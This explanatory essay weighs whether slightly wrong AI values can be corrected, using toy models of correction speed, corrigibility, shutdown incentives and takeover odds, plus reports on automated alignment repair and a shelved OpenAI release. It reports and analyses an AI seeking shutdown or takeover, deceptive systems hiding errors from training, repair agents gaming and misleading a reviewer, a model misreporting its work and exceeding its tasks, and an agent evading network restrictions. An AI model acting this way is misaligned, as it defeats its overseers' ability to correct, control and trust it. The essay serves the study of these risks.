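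A simple model shows how the two speeds interact. Suppose AI systems now make 1% of the decisions that shape the future. This share doubles every *T* years until it reaches 100%, after which nobody can correct anything. Meanwhile, people halve the error in the systems' values every *H* years. The error that remains for good is

*initial error × 0.01^(T/H)*

| AI's share of decisions doubles every | People halve the error every | Permanent error, starting from 20% |
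|---|---|---|
| Year | Year | 0.2% |
| Year | 3 years | 4.3% |
| 3 months | Year | 6.3% |
| 3 months | 3 years | 13.6% |

All that matters is how fast errors are corrected relative to how fast AI spreads, so slowing the spread by half helps as much as correcting errors twice as fast. The model is optimistic, though, because it assumes that people can see the whole error and that each halving of the error is as easy as the last.

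Grace also pointed out that laws and social pressure already mostly restrain corporations and a few very strange individuals, and it wasn't obvious to her that imperfect AI would be worse. One reader replied that an AI stronger than most other agents combined would escape these limits, even if it gained that strength through slow steps that each seemed worthwhile.

Wei Dai worried instead that the arrival of very capable AI might be the last good chance to get values right, including people's own confused values. If so, AI could improve on the present and still leave people stuck with any remaining errors.

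### Errors that hide

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, accepted most of Grace's argument for a system that openly pursues a slightly wrong goal, but thought it failed for one that only pretends to share its developers' goal. Training keeps an error small by penalizing the behaviour it causes. If a system behaves well in training regardless of its real goal, training no longer pulls that goal towards the intended one, and the two could be completely different. Hubinger added that such a system might interfere with its own training, and that a system that was honest in training could start to deceive people afterwards, perhaps because a rival AI provoked it.

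In the model above, the halving time for a hidden error is infinite, so an error that starts at 20% stays at 20%. People might not realise this, because the errors they could see would still be shrinking.

However, an error isn't necessarily large just because nothing keeps it small. If a system began to deceive people when its goal was almost right, it would have a reason to protect that goal from further training. Hubinger's objection is therefore strongest if deception starts early, before training has brought the system's aims close to human ones. Nobody knows whether or when deception would start.

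### Corrigibility

Steven Byrnes suggested that people might not need to get an AI's values right if the AI is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. An AI that understood and respected people's wish to stay in control would presumably ask before doing anything drastic and irreversible. People could then change course later, even if the AI had become powerful very quickly. Alex Turner agreed, and thought that human values would still steer the future and the AI's power would serve them.

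Requiring people's permission for irreversible plans prevents a disaster only if people recognise which plans would be disastrous. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 irreversible plans, ten of which would be disasters, and people recognise nine of the ten. They would still approve the tenth, and it would go ahead.

Paul Christiano argued in a 2017 essay that a roughly corrigible AI would help repair its own errors. An AI that wants people to stay in control, he argued, would tell them about faults it finds in itself and help them build successors that are easier to correct. He compared acceptable outcomes to a broad basin of attraction. A ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, so its starting point doesn't have to be exact.

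An invented rule shows what this claim requires. Let *e* be the AI's error before a round of repair, and suppose that the error afterwards is

*e × (0.5 + e)*

An AI with a very small error in its values helps with repair, so each round removes nearly half of the error. A larger error makes the AI more obstructive, and above 0.5 the error grows despite repair. An error that starts at 0.4 falls to 0.36, then 0.31, then 0.25, and eventually disappears, while one that starts at 0.6 rises to 0.66, then 0.77, then 0.97.

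But developers also make their systems more capable between repairs, which can introduce new errors. If each round adds 0.04, an error that starts below 0.4 settles at 0.1. If each round adds more than 0.0625, there is no basin, and even an AI that starts with no error eventually goes wrong. So Christiano's claim could be false of a system that changes quickly, even if it is true of one that stays much the same.

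### Whether corrigibility is fragile too

Yudkowsky considers corrigibility a less hopeless target than exact human values, but he still expects attempts at it to fail disastrously. An AI whose goals differ at all from people's has a reason to take control, whatever those goals are, and a corrigible AI must somehow not act on that reason.

In 2015, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues looked for a utility function that would make an AI accept being switched off, and found none they considered satisfactory. Suppose an AI expects a score of 100 if it keeps working. If shutdown scores 0, it has a reason to disable the off switch. If shutdown scores 150, it has a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by frightening its operators. If shutdown also scores 100, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to repair a broken switch.

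A design that depends on such an exact balance looks extremely fragile, though how fragile it is in practice depends on how much effort interfering takes. If that effort lowers the AI's score by one point, any shutdown score between 99 and 101 is safe. A more capable AI would probably need less effort to interfere, which would narrow the safe range just as mistakes became more dangerous.

Christiano had in mind a different kind of system, one that has learned to want what its overseers want, including for them to stay in control. Carlsmith knows of no good argument that this kind of corrigibility is fragile. It could still fail if the AI's idea of permission were slightly wrong, for example if it counted a click at the bottom of a forty-page form as consent. People would object, and an AI that cared about their objections would change its idea of permission. But if its idea of what counts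 as an objection were also slightly wrong, it might not make that change. The basin of attraction, if it exists, probably protects against errors in most of an AI's values, but much less against errors in the values it relies on to correct the rest.

### Whether fragility needs extreme optimization

A paperclip maximizer would produce hardly anything of human value even if it tried only mildly. Carlsmith thinks this example misleads people, because wanting paperclips is very different from having human values, not slightly different. He suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. In everyday work, it would probably act much like an AI with the right concepts. It is much less clear how hard it would have to optimize, and in what situations, before their behavior diverged.

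He mentions another pair of similar values: average utilitarianism, which aims for the highest average welfare, and total utilitarianism, which aims for the highest total. Suppose there are 10,000 units of resources, and a person who receives *r* units has a welfare of √*r* − 1. If the population is fixed at 100 and everyone gets an equal share, each person has a welfare of 9. Both kinds of utilitarian would want to double the resources, since that raises each person's welfare to about 13.1.

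If each of them can also choose the population, again with the original 10,000 units, the total utilitarian creates 2,500 people with a welfare of 1 each, and the average utilitarian creates one person with a welfare of 99. Each would consider the other's ideal world a disaster. The average utilitarian's world has about 4% of the best possible value by the total standard, and the total utilitarian's world has about 1% by the average standard. They agreed when they had fewer options, but adding the choice of population was enough to make them disagree.

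Carlsmith therefore thinks some degree of extremity matters to the case for fragility, though how much is an open question. On the standard view, a superintelligence optimizes extremely hard simply because it is superintelligent. He suspects this view overlooks how values themselves can differ. An AI might care only about the next few hours, refuse to lie whatever the consequences, or be nearly satisfied with a small amount of resources. Even very different goals can be compatible. For example, a paperclip maximizer would fully satisfy someone whose goal is for at least one paperclip to exist.

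People with superintelligent help might also optimize extremely hard. Carlsmith wonders why they shouldn't, since a less optimized future sounds like a worse one. One answer is that people may be wrong about their own values, and they have more chance to discover the mistake if they haven't pushed the future to an extreme.

### Many agents

People often find fragility less plausible when many agents share power. Carlsmith doesn't see a strong reason for this, at least from the point of view of somebody whose exact values none of them shares. If one AI would fill the universe with paperclips, a hundred AIs might fill it with paperclips, staples and drawing pins. With more agents, there is a better chance that one of them shares that person's values, but if value is fragile, that agent has to share them almost exactly.

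He considers whether rivals would stop one another from pushing anything to extremes, but can't think of a convincing example. An agent with rivals has fewer options, but it can still optimize as hard as it likes among those that remain. He takes more seriously the idea that agents who have to deal with one another create something healthier than a universe divided into separate private domains, though he would like an explanation of how.

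One of his readers answered that agents could value one another's autonomy. Each would optimize its own part of the future and want the others to be able to do the same, so an agent with quite different values could still let you live as you chose. The reader was unsure whether respect for autonomy is itself fragile, since agents might reject it on reflection. Respect for autonomy also protects only those who already have a part of the future, and only if the others count them as agents. Hanson's proposal that humans and robots live under shared law has the same limitation, but it doesn't require the robots to value anybody's autonomy for its own sake.

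### Aiming at a narrow target and trading

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that very few futures are close to the best. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they consider whether people might reach one of these futures anyway. A narrow target can still be easy to hit if enough people aim at it and can correct their aim. For example, very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for them.

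They doubt that most people will aim at the same thing. People today agree about health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. People have also done little moral reflection, and their values may diverge as they do more. Even two people convinced that only happiness matters would need to agree on which experiences are happiest, out of a vast range that nobody has had yet.

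MacAskill and Moorhouse also challenge Yudkowsky's reason for trusting people more than AI. They think shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target. If people do converge, it is probably because of something that influences any mind that reflects, such as the strength of the arguments, and that might influence AI systems too.

They put more hope in trade. Suppose most people would be content with a pleasant civilization in the Milky Way, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the roughly 20 billion other galaxies within reach, both groups get almost everything they want. Groups can also share the same resources. For example, those who value only bliss and those who value only wisdom might agree to create people who have both.

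Trade works less well between groups that both want as many resources as possible for their own very specific purposes. It can even work worse between groups with similar values than between groups with different ones. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia cares about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, because nobody can worship two gods at once. An AI with nearly human values might be in Bob's position, wanting the same stars as people do for a slightly different purpose.

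Threats are a further danger. Somebody who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless those who do care hand over resources. If bad things count for more than good things, carrying out even a few threats could cancel much of the future's value. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that a small group might hold all the power, or that a majority might ban things that a minority treasures but the majority has no use for.

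MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments for convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after more thought he settled on 5% to 10%. These are rough personal judgements. Trade can contain an AI's errors only while people still control something useful to the AI that it can't simply take.

### How an AI would judge a human-run future

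Carlsmith points out that fragility would give an AI with slightly wrong values a reason to seize power. If slightly different values lead to worthless futures, the AI would regard a future run by humans as nearly worthless. Most writers ask instead how bad an AI's ideal future would be for people.

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attempt is worth 0, and a human-run future is worth *h*. If the AI has no scruples about the means, it will try to take over whenever its chance of success is greater than *h*. A 2% chance is enough if *h* is 0.01, but if *h* is 0.95, the AI will wait unless its chance is above 95%.

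If the AI is so powerful that it would almost certainly succeed in taking over, fragility hardly affects whether it tries, though it would still affect what the AI did with the world. With a 99.9% chance of success, the AI would try even if a human-run future gave it 99% of what it wanted. Carlsmith notes that even a very virtuous superintelligence might have some reason to take over in this situation, unless it objected to taking over as such.

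People can raise *h* by promising AI systems a share of the future. Suppose an AI could get 99% of the value it wants from one star system and would need all the galaxies for the last 1%. A credible promise of one star system would raise *h* to at least 0.99 and take almost nothing from anyone else. The same promise would be worth practically nothing to an AI that valued every additional star as much as the first.

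People might also care directly about how things go for AI systems, or AI systems might care about how things go for people. Carlsmith thinks a little of this kindness could easily make the fragility claim false. A commenter objected that an AI wanting things to go well by human standards still has to work out what those standards imply in situations unlike any people have faced, and its answer may differ from theirs.

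### Correction in practice

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an Anthropic test of whether AI can speed up the repair work. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, mainly in open models with at most about seven billion weights. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and testing each one with about half an hour of training on one chip.

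The agents' score was a geometric mean across several benchmarks, so a method that left any one unimproved scored zero. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and did better than no treatment in almost all the simulated conversations. When the agents optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize, which is consistent with Goodhart's law.

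On average, the agents took about six hours to beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers. Anthropic reports that they closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for the humans. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

In the test most relevant to future systems, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It raised the model's alignment score to 65% in about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

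In Grace's terms, this is evidence that AI can make correction faster. *Alignment is not solved* similarly argues that automating the engineering would help researchers enormously, even if their judgement about what to try proved hard to automate. But Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect correction to fall behind improvements in ability. Some faults may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, so each test of a repair would take much longer. Abilities are easier to measure and might improve faster. The team also did not test whether its repairs survive extensive further training.

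The agents also need a benchmark for each fault, and no benchmark exists for faults that nobody has anticipated. The team's blog post is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which fits the evidence better.

Chen and colleagues caught the repairing agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the automated reviewer about what they were doing. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. The team warns that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

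In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of faults like these. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform.

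The decision shows that a developer can find such a fault before release and give up a product because of it, but also that a new version can be worse than the one before. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing difficult tasks and less likely to give up on them early. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. If that tension is general, making systems more capable will keep adding errors of the kind that can destroy Christiano's basin.

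OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about seven weeks after shelving the earlier version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as better at complex professional work, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI repaired the earlier version's faults or only reduced them enough to release it. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, is more likely than the previous Terra to stay within its task and be honest about its limitations.

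OpenAI has also relied on containment. It paused the training of its most capable models after an agent got past its network restrictions, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. This restriction limits what a model with bad values can do during training but doesn't improve its values, and OpenAI will have to relax it for any product that needs the internet.

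The Astra case is weak evidence either way about much more capable systems. OpenAI's tests caught a model that misreported its work often enough for people to notice, but they might have missed a model that misreported it only when confident nobody would check.
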